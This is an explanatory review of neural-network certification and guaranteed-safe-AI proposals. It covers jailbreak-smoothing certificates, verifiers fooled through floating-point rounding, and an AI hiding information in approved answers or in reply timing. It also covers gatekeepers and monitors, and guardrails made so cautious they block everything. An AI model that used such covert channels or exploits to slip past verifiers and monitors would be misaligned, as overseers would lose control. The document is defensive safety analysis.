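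Researchers can also certify against more realistic changes. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns networks that recognize objects indoors while a robot's camera moves. The best tools proved robustness on 93 of the 100 problems and found counterexamples on 6. But the benchmark's developers give typical movements of a hundredth of a millimeter and a four-thousandth of a degree, much less than a real robot's camera moves.

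Bound propagation can also prove properties unrelated to images. In another set of problems, the tools check a learned Lyapunov function for a neural network that controls a simulated quadrotor. Two tools settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and someone must still bound its error.

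### What certification costs

Classifiers trained without any certificate correctly label well over 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Ladner and colleagues include figures for new, state-of-the-art certified networks. TinyImageNet, the last collection in the table, has 200 categories.

| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
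|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Protection against changes of eight levels lowers ordinary accuracy by about 40 percentage points, and the certificate still covers only about a third of the images. Control engineers similarly give up performance for margin.

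Progress has been faster at the smaller radius. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) lists certified accuracies of 47.5% at 2/255 and 29.2% at 8/255 for the best networks from CROWN-IBP, then the leading method of this type. Six years later, the figures are 18.5 points higher at the smaller radius and 6.3 points higher at the larger one.

The last column of the table shows how many images the verifier could not resolve within 1,000 seconds each. If all of them were robust, the wide network at 2/255 would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The results therefore can't show which network is more robust, only which one is easier to verify. Across six networks, the unresolved cases used about 35 days of machine time.

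The competition included 60 cases from these networks. On 36 of them, this verifier had already either failed to settle the case or taken more than 100 seconds. The winning tool settled 38 of the 60.

 

SuperSimple, a very simple tool, provides a useful baseline. It searches briefly for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It settled 1,551 of the competition's 3,373 main problems, compared with 3,164 for the winner. On the 60 hard cases, it found as many counterexamples as the winner but proved nothing. A developer who cites a verifier's success rate should therefore also say how many of the same problems a basic tool can settle.

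*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* argues that there may be no fundamental trade-off between accuracy, robustness and certifiability. People can still recognize photographs after the pixel values change by eight levels, which supports the view that better classifiers are possible. A buyer still has to judge today's classifiers by their measured accuracy.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) tries to reduce computation by replacing the full certificate with a test calibrated on past data. The guarantee limits how often, on average, the test accepts an altered input whose label has changed. As with conformal prediction, a low average rate can hide a high rate for one kind of input.

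### Rounding can break the proof

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

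Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They tested 64 images on five common ways of running a network, for a total of 320 cases. The verifier had certified the network as robust in every case, but Jia and Rinard found counterexamples in 82. The number depended on the software and hardware, ranging from 6 to 25 for the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

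Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier only just accepted it, so 82 in 320 is not the error rate for ordinary photographs. It does show that an attacker who chooses the inputs can find cases where rounding matters. A looser verifier gave no false certificates for the adjusted MNIST images because it was too loose to certify any of them. They then obtained a false certificate from that verifier too, using a network they had built for the purpose.

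In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks that exploit rounding, so the robustness that the verifier computed differed from the networks' actual robustness. This matters most to a company that relies on a verifier to screen networks from outside suppliers.

Jia and Rinard warn that the common suggestion of verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary gives no guarantee, because floating-point error can be much larger in some networks. A sound remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. The developers of PyRAT, which took third place in the 2026 competition, say its floating-point arithmetic is sound on CPUs, but they do not say the same of its GPU mode, which it uses for large networks.

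Careful rounding inside the verifier does not guarantee how the network will behave on the user's machine. Researchers have designed networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but change their answers in one particular computing environment. Even a verifier that makes no mistakes will certify such a network if it examines only the exact version. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Another option is to restrict the network to coarse, fixed steps, so that rounding the results removes any difference between machines, but researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

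The competition's organizers faced the same difficulty. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample could refute another tool's proof only if it met the limits with no tolerance when the organizers ran the network in one fixed software environment. They acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on that environment.

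Ordinary bugs also caused errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, partly because of a last-minute bug, while α,β-CROWN had one and Vibecheck had none. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organizers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They hope eventually to require a proof that others can check. Until then, users of most of these tools have to trust that the program behind a "certified" result is correct.

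### Certificates for altered images

An attacker can also obtain a valid certificate for a wrong answer. Ghiasi and colleagues made large, smooth changes to images that still looked natural afterward. The changes were bigger than the original images' certified radii, so the theorem did not rule them out. In one example, a smoothed classifier labeled an altered picture of a black swan as a hook and certified that label with a large radius. The certificate was valid because every image within that radius of the altered picture also received the label "hook", and the original picture was outside it.

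| Images | Noise σ | Average radius, natural images | Average radius, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images received larger radii on average. That is true for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it is false at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image to save computing time, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Even the smaller radii are large enough to show that a user cannot treat a certificate as evidence of a correct label.

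They found the same weakness in bound propagation. Eight CROWN-IBP networks correctly labeled and certified an average of 29% of natural images at 8/255, but gave wrong but certified labels to 33% of the altered images.

Cullen and colleagues warn that such certificates may be "security theater" if users take them as proof that nobody has tampered with an input. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) adds that attackers can use the certificates themselves to find smaller changes that fool the model. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

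They also accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defenses. This is plausible, though they offer no measurements to support it. The concern is a reason to describe certificates more carefully, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorems.

### Certificates for language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce material its developers trained it to refuse. *SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts the voting idea to prompts. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A jailbreak succeeds only if it works on more than half the copies.

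The certificate covers attacks that add a string of characters to a request. It assumes that the string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the string's characters change. If randomly editing a copy of the request changes that many with probability α, the number of copies on which the attack fails follows a binomial distribution. With α = 0.8 and 11 copies, a majority vote blocks the attack 98.8% of the time.

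*SmoothLLM*'s assumption that attacks are fragile in a particular way is much stronger than anything in the theorem for images, where Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the classifier. Developers can test the assumption on known attacks, but attackers can look for others that survive the edits. For example, a request that works through its meaning may still work despite several typing errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the certificate with the same assumption.

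*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the condition by letting the attack survive a small share ε of the edits that change at least k characters. The table applies this relaxed condition to the example above.

| Share ε of such edits that the attack survives | Chance that it fails on one copy | Chance that the vote blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 72% | 94.2% |
| 30% | 56% | 66% |
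| 50% | 40% | 25% |

Once an attack's chance of failing on each copy falls below half, using more copies makes the defense worse. The revision is more transparent because it replaces a yes-or-no assumption with a number that developers can estimate. But an estimate from old attacks does not bound ε for a new one.

Other certificates avoid assumptions about the attacker by limiting what the attacker can change. Cullen and colleagues mention certificates that cover a limited number of edits to the input of classifiers for text and other sequences. But an unchanged answer may be wrong when the text has been edited. Changing one letter turns "the patient is not allergic" into "the patient is now allergic", and a medical system should respond differently to the two sentences.

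The 2026 competition included a certificate based on meaning. Its developers took sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, generated rewordings of each, and converted them all into lists of 30 numbers. The task was to determine whether a small network gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all the rewordings. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. The box only roughly matches the sentence's meaning, so some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof doesn't cover new rewordings that fall outside the box.

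These networks are also tiny. The competition's vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters, while large language models, which share their basic design, have billions. Success on the small networks does not show that the same tools could certify a chatbot.

### What a certificate establishes

Suppose a classifier receives an image and certifies its answer with an L2 radius of 1.16. Even if someone has altered the image by less than 1.16 without the user's knowledge, the original lies inside the certified region, so the classifier would have given it the same label. This means no alteration of that size can have caused the answer, even one made with a method nobody has invented yet, which testing against known attacks cannot establish.

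A certificate is most useful when something outside the classifier limits the changes to its input. If engineers have shown that a factory camera's errors never exceed two brightness levels per value, an L∞ certificate of 2/255 proves that those errors did not change the label. The factory can send images without a certificate to a human inspector. If the label controls a machine, engineers must still analyze the whole control loop, as the collisions with ACAS Xu's networks showed.

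For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, an accurate claim would be that on 66% of the test images, the network's label is correct and, in exact arithmetic, no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel value alters it.

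## Judging guaranteed safe AI proposals

A certificate for a classifier covers the answer it gives, but most harm comes from what happens afterward. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending mathematical guarantees from a system's outputs to their consequences. The paper, written by 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that testing cannot provide enough assurance. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

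Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also cite the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This example supports the use of good models more than it supports proof. Bridge engineers calculate the loads and then add a safety margin because they know the calculation leaves things out.

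### World model, specification and verifier

In the proposed design, an AI system does not act on the world directly.

1. The AI system proposes an output, such as a plan, a program or a controller.
2. A world model, which is a formal description of the surroundings, determines what the output could lead to.
3. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
4. A verifier tries to prove that the output meets the specification in the world model. The output takes effect only if the verifier succeeds.

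The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof concerns what the system proposes. Under the definition, the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of those effects.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale of rigor. The table gives three levels from each scale.

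| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | 4: formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
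| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |

A high level on one scale cannot make up for a low level on another. A level 10 verifier produces a proof short enough for people to read, but if the world model is level 1, that proof is about a simulator nobody understands. Bengio's plan to learn a distribution of world models from data would reach level 2, or level 4 if the models passed further checks.

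The paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser than its scales. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, according to the paper, but the definition also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. A developer could therefore meet the definition without ever having a usable bound, so a reviewer should ask for the proposal's grade on each of the three scales.

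The paper's eight examples differ just as much. For an AI system that translates C programs into Rust, the specification is that both versions behave identically and that the Rust version lacks certain security flaws, which is close to a theorem statement. For a medical system, the specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases", a goal that someone would still have to define.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models can be wrong, and show how to allow for it. Suppose the model has at most a 0.1% chance of error at each step. A plan proved safe for n steps is then safe with a probability of at least 0.999ⁿ, which is 90.5% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. This formula requires the 0.1% limit to hold at every step, given that the model has been right so far. If 0.1% is only each step's overall chance of error, a reviewer has to add the risks, as with the thermostat's hourly bounds.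 Over 1,000 steps they total 100%, which leaves no guarantee. The proof doesn't establish the 0.1% limit, so the limit needs separate evidence.

### "The only path to controllable AGI"

Two of the 17 researchers, Tegmark and Omohundro, had already made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They called provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

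Under the proposal, machines would act only after checking the required proofs. If terrorists wanted an AI system to design a virus and drones to spread it, the processors would not run an uncertified AI program, the DNA synthesizer would not make a sequence without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly. Neural networks would help discover methods, which other tools would turn into ordinary code with proofs attached, so the most powerful AI systems would generally not be neural networks themselves.

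Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. This is true in mathematics, where no amount of intelligence will produce a valid proof that 7 is even. But a proof about a machine shows only what is impossible in a model of it. The first thermostat proof, for example, ruled out growing swings only in a room without sensor lag. Their argument therefore also assumes that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems. This assumption is often reasonable for digital systems, but Tegmark and Omohundro give no comparable evidence for social ones.

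The word "only" in the title also implies that people cannot control AGI without proof. That goes further than saying that only proof can guarantee control, which is true by definition if a guarantee has to be a proof. In support, the paper says that hostile AI systems will very likely find any weakness that no proof excludes. That is a good reason to distrust unproved systems, but it does not show that all of them are uncontrollable. The 2024 paper, which both men also signed, recommends a mixture of methods and says that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees.

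The 2024 paper is also more modest about DNA, suggesting synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires only a list of forbidden sequences, which anyone can write down, rather than a formal definition of a sequence that is safe for humans, which nobody has.

### Does a world model solve the problem or move it?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that any guarantee will apply to a simplified model and not to the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not make the computer fail.

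Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* reaches a similar conclusion from experience with software. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million developers use, and supports formal verification as one method among several. But a developer who proves something about a world model must then persuade everyone that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, and that the developer would do better to study the threats directly.

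Another claim in the talk is that the weights of a large neural network are far too complicated for formal verification. This is a strong objection to proving that a network will behave well on its own, but a weaker one to the design above, in which the verifier checks each proposal and ignores the weights. The verifier then has to be fast enough to check every action, which is easier for planning weekly deliveries than for driving a car.

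Nora Ammann, another of the 17 researchers, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model might, for instance, predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the real temperature always does, a proof that holds for every value below 50 also holds for the real one. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation, because the model includes everything that can really happen and some things that cannot.

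Ammann's example of a useful abstraction is a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned in simulation. Its developers could not model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they approximated it with three imaginary springs, and the robot still beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified error bound. The example therefore shows that a rough model can produce good average performance, but not that it can prevent every failure.

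### A model can be too wide or too narrow

Suppose a delivery robot takes 4 seconds to cross a road and can see cars up to 80 meters away. The specification is that no car reaches the crossing while the robot is on it. Drivers are hard to predict, so the world model lets them do anything up to a top speed, and the verifier can approve a crossing only if it meets the specification whatever the drivers do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this way of modeling people.

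| Top speed in the model | Clear road needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 56 meters | The robot crosses often, and a car doing 90 km/h can hit it |
| 72 km/h | 80 meters | The robot crosses only when it sees no cars |
| 144 km/h | 160 meters | The robot never crosses, because it cannot see far enough |

The verifier works correctly with both the widest and the narrowest model. The widest model is sound, but with it the robot never leaves the pavement. With the narrowest, the verifier approves a crossing when the nearest car is 70 meters away. If that car is traveling at 90 km/h, it arrives in 2.8 seconds.

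The robot can use a model only if the model assumes that cars travel at most 80 meters in 4 seconds, or 72 km/h. If some cars go faster than that, no assumed top speed makes the model both sound and useful. Longer-range sensors or a faster robot would solve this problem, but a better proof would not.

Only measurements on the road can show whether any car exceeds 72 km/h. If an engineer records 3,000 cars and none exceeds that speed, she can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one car in 1,000 does. A robot that encounters 50 cars a day could still encounter 18 faster ones a year. Drivers may also change their behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

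The claim that a model overapproximates reality is an empirical assumption, and the guarantee is only as strong as the evidence for it. Hatfield-Dodds is right that this moves the problem to the model's assumptions. The move helps here because "no car exceeds 72 km/h" is much easier to test than "the robot is safe". It would help little if the new assumption were as hard to test as the original claim.

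An AI system that looks for efficient plans will also tend to find the places where a model is wrong. With the 50 km/h model, the plan with the least waiting is to cross whenever the nearest car is just over 56 meters away. A car going slightly over 50 km/h then breaks the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar danger for specifications, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being reliable once a system optimizes for it. The definition of guaranteed safe AI doesn't cover how wrong the model can be before the property fails, so a reviewer has to ask.

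A wide model can even force the developers to change the specification. If pedestrians in the model can run into the robot, no proof can show that the robot never touches anyone. The developers would have to promise something weaker, for example that the robot never moves toward a person less than 2 meters away.

DNA screening involves the same choice. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that a screening system doesn't need to predict the course of an illness. It could compare every protein of a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if none of these proteins could help it enter a cell. Ammann acknowledges that this would block some helpful gene therapies and that a complete system is beyond current abilities. The test could also approve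 a virus that cannot enter human cells but destroys crops.

### Monitors, short horizons and fallbacks

Ammann supplements the world model with a monitor, which can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch the system to a more cautious policy when they disagree. If a car passes at 90 km/h while the robot is waiting, the monitor detects the error in time.

It may also find the error too late. Suppose the robot uses the 50 km/h model and sets off when a car traveling at exactly that speed is 57 meters away. After 2 seconds the robot is in the middle of the road and the car is 29 meters away. The driver now accelerates at 3 meters per second squared and reaches the crossing 1.8 seconds later. The robot needs 2 seconds to get to either side, so even an instant alarm would not save it.

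Ammann therefore suggests pairing an advanced controller with a simple backup. The verifier then only has to check that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. This makes verification simpler, and engineers can often build a backup they understand well. But the check still depends on the world model. The backup can wait safely at the side of the road however fast the cars are going, but in the middle of the road it is safe only if drivers behave as the model predicts. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend giving the backup its own world model with weaker assumptions, which helps only where a safe action exists under those assumptions.

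Dickson expects that any trustworthy guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short periods are enough if the verifier keeps renewing its approval. Suppose a battery holds 10 megawatt-hours, a hospital will need 6 of them in the evening, and an AI system sells 1 every hour. If the verifier checks only that the battery will not be empty an hour from now, it approves five sales, and the hospital is 1 megawatt-hour short. If it checks that the battery can still supply the hospital in the evening, it stops the sales after four hours. To do this, the verifier needs a model that covers the time until evening, even though each approval lasts only an hour.

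Critics also worry that a clever AI system could hide harmful information in an approved answer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice could convey about ten bits. This limit is exact for the content of the answer, but the time the system takes to reply could also carry information.

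### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers, including Alfonseca and colleagues in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), argue that mathematics rules out safety proofs for very capable AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever does something unsafe.
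2. Take any harmless program P, and write a new program that runs P and then does something unsafe.
3. The new program does something unsafe exactly when P finishes.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

The theorem shows that every checker gets some program wrong or never decides it. A safety case needs a proof about only one program, which the theorem does not rule out. As CSER point out, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

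Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assume that a superintelligent system might run any program, so a proof about the system would have to cover every program. CSER answer that engineers could build a system that does not run arbitrary programs, though they concede that it may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice. In a comment under Dickson's post, Omohundro similarly says that people need to design systems whose safety can be verified.

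The argument also assumes that the checker must classify every program correctly. A verifier for guaranteed safe AI only has to be sound, so it can reject any program it can't prove safe, even if that means rejecting some safe programs and making the robot wait longer at the side of the road.

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a second impossibility result. According to NIST, the proof shows that a fixed set of guardrails "is not universally robust against adaptive adversarial prompts". Guardrails here are the filters and rules that stop a chatbot from answering prohibited requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the proof, which adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

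For every checker, the theorem gives a true statement that the checker can never verify. The proof uses the statement that every program that outputs a certain prohibited prompt is longer than n bits. A rough example shows why no checker can verify such statements when n is large.

1. Let n be a million, and suppose the checker's own code takes up 50,000 bits.
2. Write a program that goes through every possible proof until the checker accepts one showing that some prompt needs more than a million bits. The program then prints that prompt.
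3. This program needs the checker's code, the number n, which takes 20 bits, and a few instructions. It is far shorter than a million bits.
4. It has printed a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so a sound checker never accepts such a proof.

The unverifiable fact is about how far the prompt can be compressed, which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrails would block it. A chatbot that accepts only ten approved questions lets no prohibited prompt through, but the theorem still applies to its filter, because the filter cannot prove that long prompts are hard to compress. Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy therefore does not follow from the theorem.

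The proof has other weaknesses. It assumes that a program can list the prohibited prompts, because its search program goes through them in order of length. Vassilev gives another version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one of that version's two cases, the statement that is supposed to be true but unverifiable is false.

NIST recommends that companies keep monitoring and updating their guardrails instead of relying on a fixed set. That is good advice, but the evidence for it is experimental. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded.

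### What happened to ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on guaranteed safe AI since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to use advanced AI to run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would persuade the world to let powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 the programme changed direction. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the change in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialized AI for the programme's modeling and proof work. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the abilities this work required anyway, and thought the selection would probably have ended with no winner. ARIA canceled the selection and later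 moved the £18 million to software tools for formal modeling and proof.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann also reports that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely", so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

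The track's cancellation supports part of the original proposal, since its supporters had predicted that AI would make proofs much easier to produce. Dickson agreed about proofs but expected models and specifications to remain the harder part, and the pivot does not refute that.

The change of goal is a larger retreat, because a gatekeeper would protect the world from mistakes by the AI system behind it, while a firewall protects a power station from intruders. ARIA gives practical reasons for starting with software, such as faster feedback and the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks. People can also write the most accurate world models for software, because they designed the machines that run it.

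In the new thesis, Ammann is cautious about other domains. Researchers may have to verify that scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, are consistent rather than correct, and a consistent model can still be wrong. Ammann also leaves open how much work people can hand to AI agents, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are. A method meant to reduce the need to trust AI systems therefore still requires some trust in them, especially when they help write the specifications.

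The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### What the demonstrations proved

Several working systems show what such proofs can achieve. None of the four in this table has a world model that includes people.

| Demonstration | What its developers proved | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The seL4 operating-system kernel | The kernel follows its formal specification | The safety of the vehicle it runs in |
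| Perseverance's landing software | The software runs as designed | The landing itself |
| A Boeing network for avoiding collisions | It always turns away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction | Whether the two aircraft avoid a collision |
| 123 open-source libraries | Their entry points do not crash under stated conditions | Whether the programs do what their users want |

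The first row also has experimental support. In HACMS, a research programme run by the US defense agency DARPA, expert attackers tried to break into real vehicles protected by verified software, including a helicopter with people on board. The verified parts withstood the attacks. This is stronger evidence than the proof alone, because the attackers worked on real machines and could use anything the proof's model left out.

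The Boeing case shows that a failed proof can be useful too. Cofer (2023) reports that the verification tool Marabou confirmed the expected behavior when both aircraft flew in the same direction and were less than 2,750 meters apart. But Marabou also found a case in which the network does not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance. Engineers could then retrain the network or restrict its use.

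*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a sense of how easy proofs have become to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but is not confident in a system just because its developers have verified it, since verified systems still have bugs.

### Where the models are good enough

How much developers can guarantee depends on the domain. The last column of the table gives a claim they could reasonably try to support with current methods.

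| Domain | World model | Specification | A realistic claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Good, because engineers can test it against the processor | Good for crashes and access rights, often missing for intended behavior | "This program never writes outside its own memory" |
| Power grids and supply chains | Good within measured limits | Mostly good, since the limits are physical quantities | "No line overheats if demand and breakdowns stay within these ranges" |
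| Robots and cars near people | Good for the machine, rough for the people | Good for collisions, poor for other kinds of harm | "The robot avoids every car that drives below 72 km/h" |
| DNA synthesis | Poor at predicting harm | Good for a list of sequences, missing for "harmless" | "This machine refuses every sequence on the list" |
| Chatbots | None that predicts what readers will do with an answer | Missing | "This chatbot cannot send email without the user's approval" |

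Ammann and Dickson agree about much of this table. Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but does not consider it promising for chatbots. Dickson also does not expect anyone to prove that a chatbot will never misinform people. They disagree mainly about the middle rows and about whether AI will help to write good models soon enough to matter.

Engineers have measured power grid equipment for decades and already operate it within stated limits, so a verified plan can use assumptions that somebody already monitors. Those assumptions are most likely to fail during rare events and deliberate attacks, which past measurements may not include.

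The specification is often the harder part, even for ordinary software. Mike Dodds of the formal methods company Galois titled his 2025 essay on the problem *Specifications Don't Exist*. A precise specification can also fail to capture what people want. A care robot could meet the requirement "the patient never falls" by never letting the patient stand up. Researchers have tried to learn specifications from human choices instead, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that many different goals usually fit the same choices, even with unlimited data.

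Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and how, so the world model would have to include the reader's life. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and better verifiers would not solve any of these problems.

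Developers can still prove useful things about the software around a chatbot. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes research into whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Such a proof might show that nobody can steal the model or alter it without permission, but the model could still tell a patient to take the wrong dose.

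## Judging theorems about cautious oracles, debate and corrigible agents

Guaranteed safe AI designs need a world model, and for many kinds of harm nobody has a good one. Some researchers have therefore tried instead to prove safety by bounding the risk with many rival models at once, letting two AI systems expose each other's mistakes, or designing agents that accept correction.

### Cautious oracles

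*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses many candidate models, which it calls theories. It tries to bound the chance of harm under whichever theory is true, so that a guardrail can block any action whose bound is too high.

Each theory starts with a prior weight and gains weight if it predicts the data well. A simple guardrail averages the theories' harm predictions by weight, but a correct theory with little weight can have almost no effect on that average. The cautious guardrail does not use this average.

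1. Rank the theories by their current weight.
2. Keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it.
3. Use the highest chance of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.

Suppose three theories disagree about an action, and the guardrail blocks anything with more than a 5% chance of harm.

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Kept if α = 0.05 | Kept if α = 0.01 |
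|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.08 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.02 | 60% | No | Yes |

Averaging gives 1.5% and approves the action. The cautious guardrail gives 2% and approves it when α is 0.05, but gives 60% and blocks it when α is 0.01.

The theorem holds for data that arrive in any order and depend on earlier events. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound for any action. This is because the chance that unlucky data ever push the true theory's weight below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the three theories above began with equal weights, α = 0.05 gives about 85% confidence and α = 0.01 about 97%.

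This δ covers the whole run, but the limit on harm applies to each action, so the permitted risk accumulates. With a limit of 10% per action, 25 actions could bring a 93% chance of harm.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent observations that needs no α. It holds once there is enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much is enough, so a user cannot tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

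Both versions assume that the true theory is among those considered. If it is missing, even the most cautious theory considered may be too optimistic. The delivery robot's world model is too optimistic in the same way when a car drives faster than the top speed the model assumes.

Adding theories makes the set more likely to include the true one but leaves less prior weight for each. If the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, and the true theory takes 100 bits, then 95% confidence requires α to be below about 4 in 10³². The guardrail then has to keep theories a trillion trillion times less plausible than the leading one. If any of them predicts that every action is harmful, the guardrail blocks everything. The paper lists this overcaution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior to the agent.

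The experiment used a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and its average payout was the number of those features that appeared on a hidden list. A payout above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the episode. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each guardrail.

With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. It also usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With α in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

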